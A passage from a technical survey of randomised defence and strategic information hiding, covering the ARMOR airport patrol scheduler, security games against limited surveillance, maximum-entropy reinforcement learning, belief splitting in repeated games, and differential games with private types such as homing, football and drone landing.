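Pita and colleagues built ARMOR, a program that has scheduled police checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007 and dog patrols in its terminals since November of that year. The police can't cover every road, and anyone can drive around and see which ones they are covering. ARMOR computes the best mixed strategy to commit to, then draws a schedule from it.

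The police don't know whether they face, say, an amateur or a well-financed group, so the model includes several types of adversary. Type $l$ has probability $p^l$ and its own payoffs $C^l_{ij}$, where $i$ is the set of roads the police cover and $j$ is the road the adversary uses (or no attack). $R^l_{ij}$ is the payoff to the police. ARMOR chooses its probabilities $x_i$ to solve

$$\max_x\sum_l p^l\sum_i x_i R^l_{i\,j_l(x)},\qquad j_l(x)\in\arg\max_j\sum_i x_i C^l_{ij}.$$

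Each adversary type plays its best response to the probabilities, and the police choose the probabilities anticipating all those responses. The game isn't zero-sum, since even a captured attacker may gain publicity. In the largest version, the police had 784 actions and each of four adversary types had 8. ARMOR's algorithm solved it within 80 seconds, while an earlier method couldn't solve games with more than two types in 20 minutes.

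The probabilities are higher for choices that protect more valuable targets. In one illustration with three roads and two checkpoints, roads A and B lead to valuable targets and road C doesn't. A likely solution is to put the checkpoints on A and B 70% of the time and on each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. Officers can override a draw, but frequent overrides would change these probabilities and lose the guarantee that depends on them, so ARMOR warns officers when they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one.

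Pita and colleagues compared these weighted probabilities with equal probabilities for every option. On one Friday, three dog teams assigned using ARMOR's weights scored 1.37, while six teams assigned uniformly scored −1.47. These scores are calculated from the model's own payoffs and assume that attackers respond as it predicts, so they show how much the weights matter only if the model is right.

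The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. Before ARMOR, the police alternated checkpoints, so one active today would be inactive tomorrow. Under ARMOR the pattern varied, with checkpoint 2 receiving about 5% of placements in one week and 24% in another, and checkpoint 4 receiving none and then 14%. (The percentages fit 21 placements a week, so these differences are only a few placements.) The police were pleased with the system and made several arrests at its checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport. Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody knows how many arrests the old schedule would have produced, or whether anyone called off an attack because of the new one. The deployment shows that a police force can run a mixed strategy day to day, but not how much safer the airport became.

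### Attackers with limited surveillance

Someone watching an airport sees a limited number of random draws of checkpoint locations and has to estimate the probabilities from them. An, Kempe and colleagues (2012), in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, describe an attacker who watches for 20 days and strikes a week later. Based on real cases and advice from security experts, they assume that an attack takes too much preparation for anyone to see today's checkpoints and strike at once. In practice, that delay keeps the draw hidden. A software attacker might not need this preparation, so a defender who relies on randomness should check how quickly its opponent can react.

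In An and colleagues' model, the attacker starts with a belief about the defender's probabilities and updates it after each observation. If it starts with no preference among $N$ pure plans and sees plan $i$ come up $o_i$ times in $\tau$ observations, it estimates that plan's probability as

$$\frac{o_i+1}{N+\tau}.$$

The defender can do better when the attacker makes more observations. Suppose a single guard protects two targets worth 1 and 0.99. An attacker with one observation strikes whichever target it saw unguarded, and the defender loses 0.497 on average under its best strategy. If an attacker with two observations sees the guard once at each target, it believes the two are equally well protected and strikes the more valuable one. The defender can therefore guard that target more often, about 61% of the time, and lose only 0.469.

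To exploit this, the defender has to know how long the attacker watched. Go back to the targets worth 3 and 1, and suppose the attacker treats the frequencies it has seen as the true probabilities. After two observations, it strikes target 2 only if it saw the guard at target 1 both times, which happens with probability $p^2$. The defender's expected loss is

$$p^2\cdot p+(1-p^2)\cdot 3(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p\approx0.81$, where it is about 0.727. The same guard would lose 0.764 to an attacker who had watched only once, and 0.81 to one who knew the probabilities exactly. A guard who sticks to $p=\tfrac34$ loses 0.75 to all three, because both targets are then equally attractive and the attacker's beliefs make no difference. Tailoring the strategy gains 0.023 if the guess about surveillance is right and can lose 0.06 if it is wrong.

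Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, prove a general version of this result for zero-sum security games. The "lazy" defender plans for an attacker who knows its probabilities, though the real attacker has only $k$ observations. With payoffs between −1 and 1, $m$ guards and at most $d$ targets per guard, it falls short of a defender who knows $k$ and plans for it by at most

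$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk+1)}{k}}+\frac{2}{mdk+1}.$$

The total number of targets doesn't appear in the bound. For one guard covering one target, the bound is about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000, so it is weak when the attacker watches only briefly. Blum and colleagues also construct games in which the shortfall shrinks only as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$. In another construction it stays near ½, but the guards must be able to cover an enormous number of targets (more than 90,000 for an attacker with ten observations).

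The result doesn't hold for games that aren't zero-sum, where the shortfall can be close to ½ even for large $k$. In experiments on such games, An and colleagues found that a defender gains significantly by modelling limited surveillance. ARMOR's game isn't zero-sum either, so Blum's result doesn't automatically apply to it.

Blum and colleagues also mention a 2010 model by Pita and others, which is based on how people perceive probabilities. Such a model suits human attackers, but there is little reason to expect an automated attacker to share human biases. An attacker that can run its own copy of a learned policy can sample from it as many times as its resources allow, so it seems safest to assume that it knows the probabilities.

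### Policies without memory

A policy without memory may need randomness even when nobody is attacking it. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look identical to the policy. In state 1, action B earns $R$ and moves the policy to state 2. In state 2, action A earns $R$ and moves it back. In either state, the other action loses $R$ and leaves the state unchanged.

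A deterministic policy without memory has only one observation to react to, so it must always play A or always play B. At best it earns $R$ once, moves to the other state and then loses $R$ at every step. Tossing a fair coin at each step earns zero on average. With $R=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted rewards are:

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same action, from the better starting state | −8 |
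| A fair coin at every step | 0 |
| A and B in turn, from the worse starting state | 8 |
| The right action every time, with the state visible | 10 |

This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that randomising is useless against an opponent who doesn't react, because that proof covers choosing a complete plan at random. A policy that tosses the coin once and then keeps to "always A" or "always B" earns the average of those two plans, −9. Tossing again at every step can produce sequences such as A, B, B, A, which no deterministic memoryless policy can follow.

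A policy with one bit of memory doesn't need to flip a coin. It can remember its last action and alternate, which leads to at most one mistake. The online essay *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* adds that the policy could also tell the states apart if it saw its reward, so the example only works if the reward is delayed or hidden.

Designers still have reasons to do without memory. Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, say that methods that use memory to estimate the state are notoriously resource-intensive. But finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, according to a proof by Littman cited in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. Ramasubramanian and colleagues compromise by starting the defender with a small controller and adding memory states to raise its probability of success against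 an adversary whose controller has a fixed size.

A policy with memory no longer needs to randomise to make up for not knowing the state, but it still needs to randomise if an adversary is watching it. The old checkpoint schedule at Los Angeles airport alternated like the best policy in this example, so anyone who worked out the pattern could predict the next day's checkpoints.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

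Many learned policies act at random because of how engineers train them. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictability to the reward. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$J(\pi;p,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t\mid s_t]\Big],\qquad \mathcal{H}_\pi[a\mid s]=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

Here $p$ gives the transition probabilities, $r$ is the reward and $T$ is the number of steps. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

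Researchers had long noticed that such policies cope well with changes in their surroundings. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the bonus, with $\alpha=1$, protects against certain changes to the reward. A one-step version with finitely many actions shows why. An adversary sees the policy's probabilities and then subtracts $\delta(a)$ from the reward for each action $a$, subject to a budget:

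$$\log\sum_a e^{\delta(a)}\le\epsilon.$$

(It can subtract more from one action if it subtracts less from others, or even adds to them.) The most damaging choice is $\delta(a)=\log\pi(a)+\epsilon$, which takes most from the actions the policy takes most often. The policy's average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\mathcal{H}_\pi-\epsilon.$$

Because $\epsilon$ is a constant, the policy with the best worst-case reward also maximises reward plus entropy. With two actions and $\epsilon=\log2\approx0.69$, the adversary can reduce the reward by up to 0.69 if the policy always chooses the same action, but not at all if it tosses a fair coin. As with the guard, randomness helps because this adversary responds to the probabilities before it knows which action was drawn.

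Eysenbach and Levine also cover changes to the environment's dynamics, but here the guarantee applies to a different reward from the one used in training. To be robust on a positive reward $r$, the policy has to train on a pessimistic version of it,

$$\bar r=\tfrac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a].$$

The logarithm makes very low rewards especially costly, and the second term favours places where the next state $s'$ is already hard to predict. The bound is then

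$$\min_{\tilde p}J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\ge\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T\big),$$

where the minimum covers every altered set of transition probabilities $\tilde p$ within the adversary's budget. That budget is at least as large as the policy's entropy, so a larger bonus protects against larger changes. The adversary may spend it on big changes in a few states or small changes in many. The pessimistic reward is hard to compute unless the environment is equally noisy everywhere, and Eysenbach and Levine don't know how their set of allowed changes relates to the ones robust control normally uses.

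They tested the idea on simulated robots. In one task a robot arm had to put a peg in a hole, and a search program looked for the displacement of the hole that most reduced each trained policy's performance. For small displacements, policies trained with and without the entropy bonus both succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes to the hole and the ordinary policy only one. In another task, they moved a puck while the robot was pushing it, and only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the larger shifts. These disturbances are mild compared with an adaptive opponent. The search program tailored the displacement to each policy, but the hole then stayed where it was and couldn't react as the arm moved.

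### Entropy bonuses and equilibrium mixtures

Engineers often add an entropy bonus so that a policy keeps trying different actions while it learns, but the resulting randomness is generally not an equilibrium mixture. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, note that maximum-entropy learning doesn't maximise expected reward, though it does solve certain problems in which the reward varies. An equilibrium mixture instead leaves a particular opponent with nothing to exploit.

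In the guard example, the attacker strikes target 1 with probability $\tfrac14$ in equilibrium. Guarding target 1 then loses $\tfrac34\cdot1=0.75$ on average, and guarding target 2 loses $\tfrac14\cdot3=0.75$. Because the two posts are equally good against this attacker, even the smallest entropy bonus pushes a guard who learns against it to an even split. An attacker who notices will always strike target 1, and the guard will lose 1.5 on average, which is twice the equilibrium loss and more than it would lose by standing visibly at target 1. The guard's equilibrium probability of guarding target 1, $\tfrac34$, is the one that makes the *attacker* indifferent, so the guard can't learn it from its own rewards against an attacker who never reacts.

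Training against an attacker who does react changes the result. The guard then maximises

$$-\max\{3(1-p),\,p\}+\alpha\mathcal{H}(p).$$

Just below $p=\tfrac34$, raising $p$ reduces the loss at a rate of 3 and the entropy at a rate of $\log3\approx1.1$, so the guard stays at $\tfrac34$ for any $\alpha$ below about 2.7. In this game, the reacting opponent produces the right mixture, and a moderate entropy bonus doesn't change it.

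Exploration noise may also be gone by the time a policy faces a real adversary, because engineers often deploy the most probable action at each step. Training can remove it too, as it did for the football policies that Casper and colleagues attacked. Those policies' choices were close to certain, so sampling hid little from an attacker.

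## Deciding how much behaviour should reveal of private information

A defender can hide its next action by randomising, but it may also have private information that it needs to hide for longer, such as where a drone will land or which play a football team has called. In game theory, this information is the defender's type. The defender benefits from knowing its type only if it acts on that knowledge, but an adversary who watches its actions can then work out the type. The defender therefore has to decide how much its behaviour should depend on its type, and when.

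### Updating a belief

Suppose there are $I$ possible types, the adversary gives type $i$ probability $p_i$, and a defender of type $i$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_i(a)$. After seeing $a$, the adversary updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,\pi_i(a)}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi_j(a)}.$$

For example, suppose a drone is equally likely to be heading for pad A or pad B. It swerves left 80% of the time if its target is A and 40% of the time if its target is B. The adversary's probability for A rises to $0.8/(0.8+0.4)=\tfrac23$ after a left swerve and falls to $0.2/(0.2+0.6)=\tfrac14$ after a right swerve. The drone swerves left 60% of the time overall, so the new beliefs average $0.6\cdot\tfrac23+0.4\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac12$, the same as the starting belief. This average stays the same whatever swerve probabilities the defender chooses, so the defender can only change how widely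 the adversary's beliefs spread around it.

The defender can also work backwards, choosing the beliefs first and then the behaviour that produces them. Suppose it wants the belief to become $p^k$ with probability $\lambda^k$, where the $p^k$ average to $p$. It assigns one action to each $p^k$, and type $i$ takes the $k$-th action with probability

$$\frac{\lambda^k p^k_i}{p_i}.$$

This is known as belief splitting. If all types behave alike, the belief stays at $p$ and the behaviour is non-revealing.

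### The concave-value theorem

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied how far a player should use its private information in a long repeated game. In the simplest version, chance picks one of two payoff matrices, A with probability $p$ or B with probability $1-p$, and only the defender learns which. The two players then play that matrix for many rounds, with the defender picking rows to raise the payoff and the adversary picking columns to lower it. Each sees the other's past choices, but the adversary doesn't see the payoffs, since they could reveal the matrix.

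Let $u(p)$ be the value of one round if the defender ignores what it knows, so that both players in effect face the average matrix $pA+(1-p)B$. Aumann and Maschler proved that, as the number of rounds grows, the value per round approaches $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$, where $\operatorname{cav}u$ is the smallest concave function that lies on or above $u$. A concave function never dips below the straight line between two of its points. With $n$ rounds, the defender can get more than $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$ per round, but the excess shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

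The defender can secure $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$ by splitting the belief once, in the first round, and then playing the best non-revealing strategy for whichever belief results. The defender then gets a weighted average of $u$ at the new beliefs, and the best such average is $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$. This works even if the adversary miscalculates its beliefs, because the non-revealing strategy guarantees its average payoff against every column.

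Over a long game, the defender can't average much more than $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$ per round. The expected squared changes in the belief $p$, added over the whole game, can't exceed $p(1-p)$, which is at most $\tfrac14$. Over 10,000 rounds, that allows a typical change of only 0.005 per round. The two types must therefore act almost alike in most rounds, and the defender earns about $u$ at the current belief. Since the beliefs average to $p$, the average of $u$ over them is at most $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$.

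### Hiding everything or revealing everything

Take the matrices

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average matrix has $p$ and $1-p$ on its diagonal. A defender that ignores its information plays the top row with probability $1-p$ and earns $u(p)=p(1-p)$ whichever column the adversary picks. This function is concave, so $\operatorname{cav}u=u$ and the defender should reveal nothing in a long game.

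At $p=\tfrac12$, a defender that plays top in A and bottom in B earns $\tfrac12$ on average in the first round, but this reveals the matrix to the adversary, which then picks the column of zeros in every later round. Over 100 rounds, the defender earns $\tfrac12$ in total, compared with 25 if it never uses its information. It can earn slightly more than 25 by hiding its information for 99 rounds and using it in the last one, when the adversary has no time left to react, for a total of 25.25.

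If the 1s become −1s, the conclusion reverses:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $u(p)=-p(1-p)$, which is negative for $0<p<1$. The smallest concave function at or above it is zero everywhere. The defender achieves this value by playing bottom in A and top in B. The adversary learns the matrix after one round but can't exploit it, because the defender's row contains only zeros. If the defender hid its type at $p=\tfrac12$, it would lose a quarter of a point per round.

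### Revealing part of the truth

A classic game with three columns shows why a defender might want to reveal only part of its information:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two columns of the average matrix pay $4p$ and $4(1-p)$ whichever row the defender plays. The third pays $4p-2$ for top and $2-4p$ for bottom. The defender picks the row that makes the third column positive, and the adversary picks the cheapest column, so

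$$u(p)=\min\{4p,\;4(1-p),\;|4p-2|\}.$$

| Belief that the matrix is A | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u(p)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from ½, a defender that hides its type earns 0. A defender that reveals its type moves the belief to 0 or 1 and also earns 0. But the defender can split the belief into ¼ and ¾ with probability ½ each, and then it earns 1 per round. From the formula for belief splitting, the probabilities are:

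| | Play top in every round | Play bottom in every round |
|---|---|---|
| If the matrix is A | ¾ | ¼ |
| If the matrix is B | ¼ | ¾ |

If the adversary sees the defender play top, it assigns probability ¾ to A, and the top row of the average matrix is $(3,1,1)$. If it sees bottom, it assigns probability ¼ to A, and the bottom row is $(1,3,1)$. In both cases the defender gets at least 1, whichever column the adversary chooses.

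The defender gains from randomising here even though the adversary sees every row it plays, because the adversary does not see the plan that produced the row. A complete plan specifies a row for each matrix, such as "top in A, bottom in B". If the adversary knew the plan as well as the row, it would learn either everything or nothing about the matrix, and the defender would earn 0. This is consistent with the earlier proof that randomness is useless against an adversary who sees the draw, since the draw in that proof is a complete plan.

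The payoff of 1 is an average over types, and one type can do badly. If the adversary answers top with the third column, a defender in A earns 2 but a defender in B loses 2. A developer with many copies of a policy may care only about the average, while the owner of one copy may not.

Belief splitting can help in a single encounter too. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, work through a version of the beer-quiche game, a standard example from economics. The informed player is either tough or weak and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. An opponent sees the breakfast and decides whether to bully the player or defer. The informed player's payoffs are:

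| | Tough | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, then bullied | 2 | −2 |
| Beer, then deferred to | 1 | 0 |
| Quiche, then bullied | 1 | −1 |
| Quiche, then deferred to | 0 | 2 |

One player in three is tough, and the rest are weak. If both types have the same breakfast, quiche is the better choice and earns −⅓ on average. The average is also −⅓ if the tough type has beer and the weak type has quiche. In equilibrium, the tough type always has beer and the weak type has beer a quarter of the time, which halves the average loss to ⅙. The opponent always bullies a player who has quiche. It believes a player who has beer is tough with probability ⅔, and bullies that player half the time.

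### Differential games with private types

A robot's controls vary continuously, and any action it takes to send or withhold a signal also moves it. Differential games model such contests. The state $x$ changes at the rate $\dot x=f(x,u,v)$, where $u$ is the informed player's control and $v$ is the opponent's. Type $i$ has a running cost $l_i$ and a final cost $g_i(x(T))$. In much of this work the informed player minimises a cost rather than maximising a payoff, so the largest convex function below the non-revealing value replaces the smallest concave function above it.

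Pierre Cardaliaguet introduced differential games with asymmetric information in 2007. Oliu-Barton (2014) explains in *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* that each player in Cardaliaguet's model may have a private type, and both observe all past controls. Cardaliaguet proved that these games have a value when the dynamics and costs are bounded and change smoothly enough, Isaacs' condition holds, and chance draws the two types independently. Oliu-Barton extended the result to correlated types, which can arise when, say, drones with valuable cargo tend to attract better-equipped attackers.

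Isaacs' condition requires that, at any instant, neither player gains by seeing the other's control first. For one-sided information, it says that for every state $x$, belief $p$ and vector $\xi$ (which represents how the value changes with the state),

$$\min_u\max_v\Big[f(x,u,v)^{\top}\xi+\sum_i p_i l_i\Big]=\max_v\min_u\Big[f(x,u,v)^{\top}\xi+\sum_i p_i l_i\Big].$$

Isaacs' condition holds when each player pushes only its own body and is penalised for its own effort. It fails if, for example, $\dot x=(u-v)^2$, where the first player chooses $u$ to keep $x$ small, the opponent chooses $v$, and both controls lie between −1 and 1. If the first player sees $v$ before choosing, it can copy it and keep the speed at zero. If it has to choose first, its best choice is $u=0$, and the opponent can then make the speed 1. The players are in effect playing matching pennies at every instant, and would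 have to randomise just to hide their next controls. Under Isaacs' condition, neither player needs to randomise when both know the type, so any randomising that remains when the type is private serves to manage information.

### How many actions a player needs to mix

Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues prove that, even with infinitely many controls to choose from, an informed player needs to randomise over at most $I$ actions at any decision point, where $I$ is the number of types. The uninformed player needs at most $I+1$.

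They start by dividing time into short steps and letting the opponent respond after it sees the informed player's control. For each belief $p'$, they compute the non-revealing cost $\tilde V(p')$, which is the cost when both players act for one step as if nobody knew more than $p'$. Isaacs' condition guarantees that this needs only one control from each player. The informed player then chooses how to split the belief:

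$$V(p)=\min\sum_{k=1}^{I}\lambda^k\,\tilde V(p^k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{k=1}^{I}\lambda^k p^k=p.$$

With two types, $\tilde V$ is a curve over the beliefs from 0 to 1. Where the curve bulges upwards, the informed player can lower its cost to a straight line that touches the curve at two points, each corresponding to one belief and one control. With $I$ types, the belief has $I-1$ free coordinates, and $I$ points are enough to reach any part of the lower surface. As the time steps shrink, the resulting strategy approaches an equilibrium of the continuous game.

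The uninformed player solves a different problem, called the dual game. It keeps one number for each type instead of a belief. Each number is the result that type would get from its best response to the uninformed player's equilibrium strategy, and the uninformed player chooses controls so that no type does better than its number. In the beer-quiche game, the numbers are 1.5 for the tough type and −1 for the weak type. The $I$ numbers can all vary freely, whereas probabilities must add up to 1, and this extra degree of freedom is why the bound is $I+1$.

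Aumann, Maschler and later researchers had found this structure in repeated games, where the informed player needs to split the belief only in the first round. In a differential game, the informed player may need to split the belief several times, depending on the dynamics and the costs.

The bound makes the search much smaller. Without it, there are $U^{2K}$ possible sequences if each player chooses from $U$ actions at each of $K$ steps. With two types and 10 steps, the bound limits the informed player's problem to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ branches and the uninformed player's to $3^{10}=59{,}049$, however many actions are available.

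The proof assumes that both players know the dynamics, the possible costs and the starting probabilities of the types, and that they observe the state and each other's controls. It also assumes deterministic dynamics. With random disturbances, the informed player can't steer the other player's belief precisely, and the formula gives only a lower bound on the informed player's cost. A robot that plans with the formula could therefore do worse than the formula predicts.

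### The homing game

In 1979 G. Hexner solved a differential game that is a useful test because its exact solution is known. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with two targets. The informed player has a target at $z$ or $-z$ and wants to finish closer to it than its opponent, who doesn't know which target is the real one. Each player's objective also penalises that player's own acceleration.

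Hexner's solution reduces each player's control to one number, $\tilde\theta_1$ or $\tilde\theta_2$, which says where the player is steering. The real target is $\theta=-1$ or $\theta=1$, and the part of the informed player's cost that depends on this choice is

$$\mathbb E\int_0^T\Big[d_1(t)(\tilde\theta_1-\theta)^2-d_2(t)(\tilde\theta_2-\theta)^2\Big]dt.$$

The weights $d_1$ and $d_2$ measure how much it hurts each player at time $t$ to steer for the wrong place. Let $p$ be the probability that $\theta=-1$. If both players steer for the average target, the expected squared error is $4p(1-p)$, and cost builds up at the rate

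$$4p(1-p)\,(d_1-d_2).$$

So the value is a multiple of $p(1-p)$, as in the first two matrix games. The informed player minimises the value, so it should hide the real target while the multiple is negative and reveal it fully once the multiple becomes positive. It switches from hiding to revealing at the time $t_r$ that minimises $\int_0^t(d_1-d_2)\,ds$. Until then, both players head for the average target, which is the midpoint if both targets are equally likely. Afterwards, they go straight for the real one.

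In the version Ghimire and his co-authors use for testing, the game lasts one second and the informed player reveals its target after half a second. The game penalises the opponent's effort in the direction that separates the two targets four times as heavily as the informed player's, so starting late hurts the opponent more.

The 2024 work also adds constraints on the state, such as a minimum distance from the opponent. An informed player that breaks a constraint receives an infinite penalty, so the opponent tries to force a violation whenever it can. Ghimire and colleagues prove that the game still has a value under these constraints. In their simulated one-on-one game, the constrained player must keep away from its opponent while trying to get nearer the target.

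### Solvers for hidden goals

*Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2025) turns the bound into an algorithm called CAMS, which works backwards from the final time. At each step it samples many states and beliefs, finds the best small set of actions and signalling probabilities for each, and trains a neural network to predict the resulting value everywhere else.

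They first compared CAMS with methods built for games with a finite number of actions. One was CFR+, from a family of methods that researchers have used to build poker programs. On a one-step homing game with grids of 16 to 144 actions, the other methods took longer as the grid grew, but CAMS doesn't use a grid, so its running time wasn't affected. On a four-step game, CAMS came much closer to the exact solution than Deep-CFR, a neural-network method from the same family as CFR+.

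The football paper repeats these tests and adds JPSPG, which handles continuous actions by making small random changes to the players' strategies and measuring the effect. On the same type of graphics processor, the four-step game took 17 hours with CAMS, 24 with JPSPG, and 29 or 34 with Deep-CFR, depending on the grid. Deep-CFR could choose from only 9 or 16 actions, but the researchers scored accuracy by distance from the exact continuous action. Part of Deep-CFR's error may therefore come from the coarse grid, though JPSPG had no grid and also did badly.

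On a 10-step game, CAMS hid the target for 0.60 seconds on average, compared with 0.5 in the exact solution. More steps give a better approximation to continuous time, but prediction errors pass from each step to the one before, and the computation needed to control them can grow exponentially with the number of steps. To reduce the cost, Ghimire and colleagues used a multigrid method, which corrects a solution with fine time steps by solving a cheaper problem with coarse ones:

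| Time steps | Hours without multigrid | Hours with multigrid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 27.6 | 10.9 |
| 16 | 46.2 | 17.8 |

The bound also helps ordinary reinforcement learning. Ghimire's team built policy networks that output only $I$ or $I+1$ candidate actions, with a probability for each, and compared them with three methods that chose from 100 fixed actions. The new networks learned accurate strategies. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and MMD, a method designed for games, failed to do so across a range of settings, while R-NaD did better than both with little tuning. The team suspects that PPO and MMD struggle because the equilibrium gives most actions zero probability. All these tests used homing games with two targets and no random disturbances, which suit the theory well.

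### Football with 22 players

If the dynamics are known and differentiable, a program can write out every branch of the reduced game and optimise them together. For one starting position in the 10-step homing game, this took 5 minutes on a laptop and matched the exact solution. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to American football, with 11 players on each side.

The offence has two plays. In the first, the running back pushes forward through the middle. In the second, the quarterback throws, and the offence is rewarded for how far its most advanced player gets. Each player is a point that accelerates in two dimensions. To model a tackle, opponents who come close have their velocities blended and lose some of their ability to accelerate. Even with only 10 values for each direction of acceleration, the full game would have about $10^{440}$ sequences (22 players, two directions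 and 10 steps). The reduced version took 30 minutes on a laptop.

In the solution, the offence hides its play for half a second. Ghimire and colleagues call this comparable to coaches' estimates of about one second, which is twice as long. Existing solvers couldn't handle the football game, so instead of comparing against one, they let each team switch to a best response against the other's final strategy. The players' movements changed little, which suggests the solution is close to an equilibrium of the model.

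The model leaves out much of real football. A single controller moves each team and sees every player's exact position and speed. The defence knows that there are only two plays and how likely each one is, and the model does not simulate the ball's flight. The result shows that the method can handle many continuous actions when the opponent has few possible plans. It is much weaker evidence for an opponent with hundreds of plans, because the number of branches grows as $I^K$. Ten types over 10 steps would allow ten billion branches.

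### Planning fast enough for a robot

A robot pushed off course can't wait 30 minutes, or even 5, for a new plan. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) speeds up the calculation for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs by separating signalling from control. Its program starts with trial probabilities for each type's signals and works out the resulting belief at every branch. With those beliefs fixed, the Riccati equation, a standard tool in control engineering, gives the best controls directly. The program then adjusts the signalling probabilities to lower the cost and repeats the process.

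The test problems have 10 time steps and an eight-dimensional state, consisting of the positions and velocities of two players in a plane. In the homing game, the program matched the exact solution in under a minute, compared with 5 minutes for the method used on football. During play, it re-solved the rest of the game in 71.5 milliseconds on average, which the team describes as about 10 solutions a second. The standard deviation was almost 60 milliseconds, so some solutions probably took longer than the 100 milliseconds between steps.

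Ghimire and colleagues also tested whether replanning helps. A drone had two possible landing zones, and random disturbances altered the velocity of the adversary chasing it. Over 1,600 runs, replanning at every step lowered the drone's cost by 0.105 on average compared with following the original plan (95% confidence interval 0.088 to 0.123). The standard deviation was 0.366, so the benefit in any one run was uncertain.

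The disturbances affected the adversary's motion, not the drone's, so the drone could still send exactly the signals it intended. The test doesn't cover signals blurred by noise. The method also requires a small number of types and a known starting belief, and it computes only the informed player's strategy. Ghimire's team leaves a fast method for the uninformed player to future work.

### Hiding a capability

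A defender may want to hide what it can do rather than where it is going. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, study a player with one of two sets of capabilities. The opponent sees how the player moves but not the effort behind the movement. To stay hidden, both types have to move in exactly the same way:

$$B(\theta_1)\,u_{\theta_1}=B(\theta_2)\,u_{\theta_2},$$

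where $B(\theta)$ converts the effort of type $\theta$ into movement. In their example, an evader is 1.5 times as strong along one axis as along the other, and the pursuer doesn't know which axis is the strong one. For both types to move alike, each must push 1.5 times as hard as the other type along its own weak axis.

Milzman and Maity prove that in any equilibrium of their game, the types behave identically until some time $\tilde s$, then separate and play as if everyone knew the type. For a fixed $\tilde s$, the Riccati equation gives the best controls before and after $\tilde s$. A one-dimensional search then finds the $\tilde s$ that is best for the evader.

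They tested this in a 10-second chase. The pursuer's effectiveness fell from about 1.0 to 0.2 around the fifth second, while the evader's rose from about 0.15 to 0.8. In all four versions, which differed in how abruptly the advantage shifted from pursuer to evader, the evader did best by hiding its strong axis for part of the game and then revealing it. When the shift was more abrupt, the best time to reveal it was closer to the fifth second, and the evader gained more from hiding.

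This result depends on each type following a deterministic rule, so that the first difference in movement reveals the type completely. That rules out partial revelation, which was the only way to gain anything in the three-column game. The evader also chooses its strategy before it learns its type, and one type might later prefer to deviate from that strategy. Milzman and Maity do not establish when an equilibrium exists, so the revelation times they compute are only candidates.

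### Randomness that looks like the environment's

All these solvers assume that the controls determine movement exactly. In a noisy environment, accidental movements can help hide a defender's goal. *Anonymous Stochastic Routing* (Erturk and Xu, 2019) studies a traveller who wants to reach a secret goal in a network quickly while an adversary watches the whole route and guesses which place on it was the goal. The traveller sometimes goes astray by chance and can combine these accidents with deliberate detours, accepting a longer journey to lower the chance that the adversary guesses correctly.

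A single fork in the road shows how the two kinds of randomness combine. Suppose the traveller's goal is equally likely to lie to the left or the right, and that 20% of its steps slip onto the wrong road. If it always aims for its goal, an adversary who sees it go left believes with probability 0.8 that the goal is on the left. If it deliberately aims for the wrong road with probability $q$, the adversary's belief after seeing a road taken is

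$$0.8(1-q)+0.2q=0.8-0.6q.$$

To bring this down to 0.6, the traveller has to aim wrongly a third of the time, compared with 40% of the time if there were no slips.

This works only if the adversary can't tell a slip from a deliberate wrong turn. If a slip looks different, perhaps because the traveller skids, the adversary can work out which road the traveller was aiming for. Its belief that this road leads to the goal is then $1-q$, as if there were no noise. A traveller that always aimed for its goal would reveal the goal completely, even when it slipped, and one that aimed wrongly a third of the time would leave the adversary's belief at ⅔ instead of 0.6.

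## Protecting a defence against repeated attempts and queries

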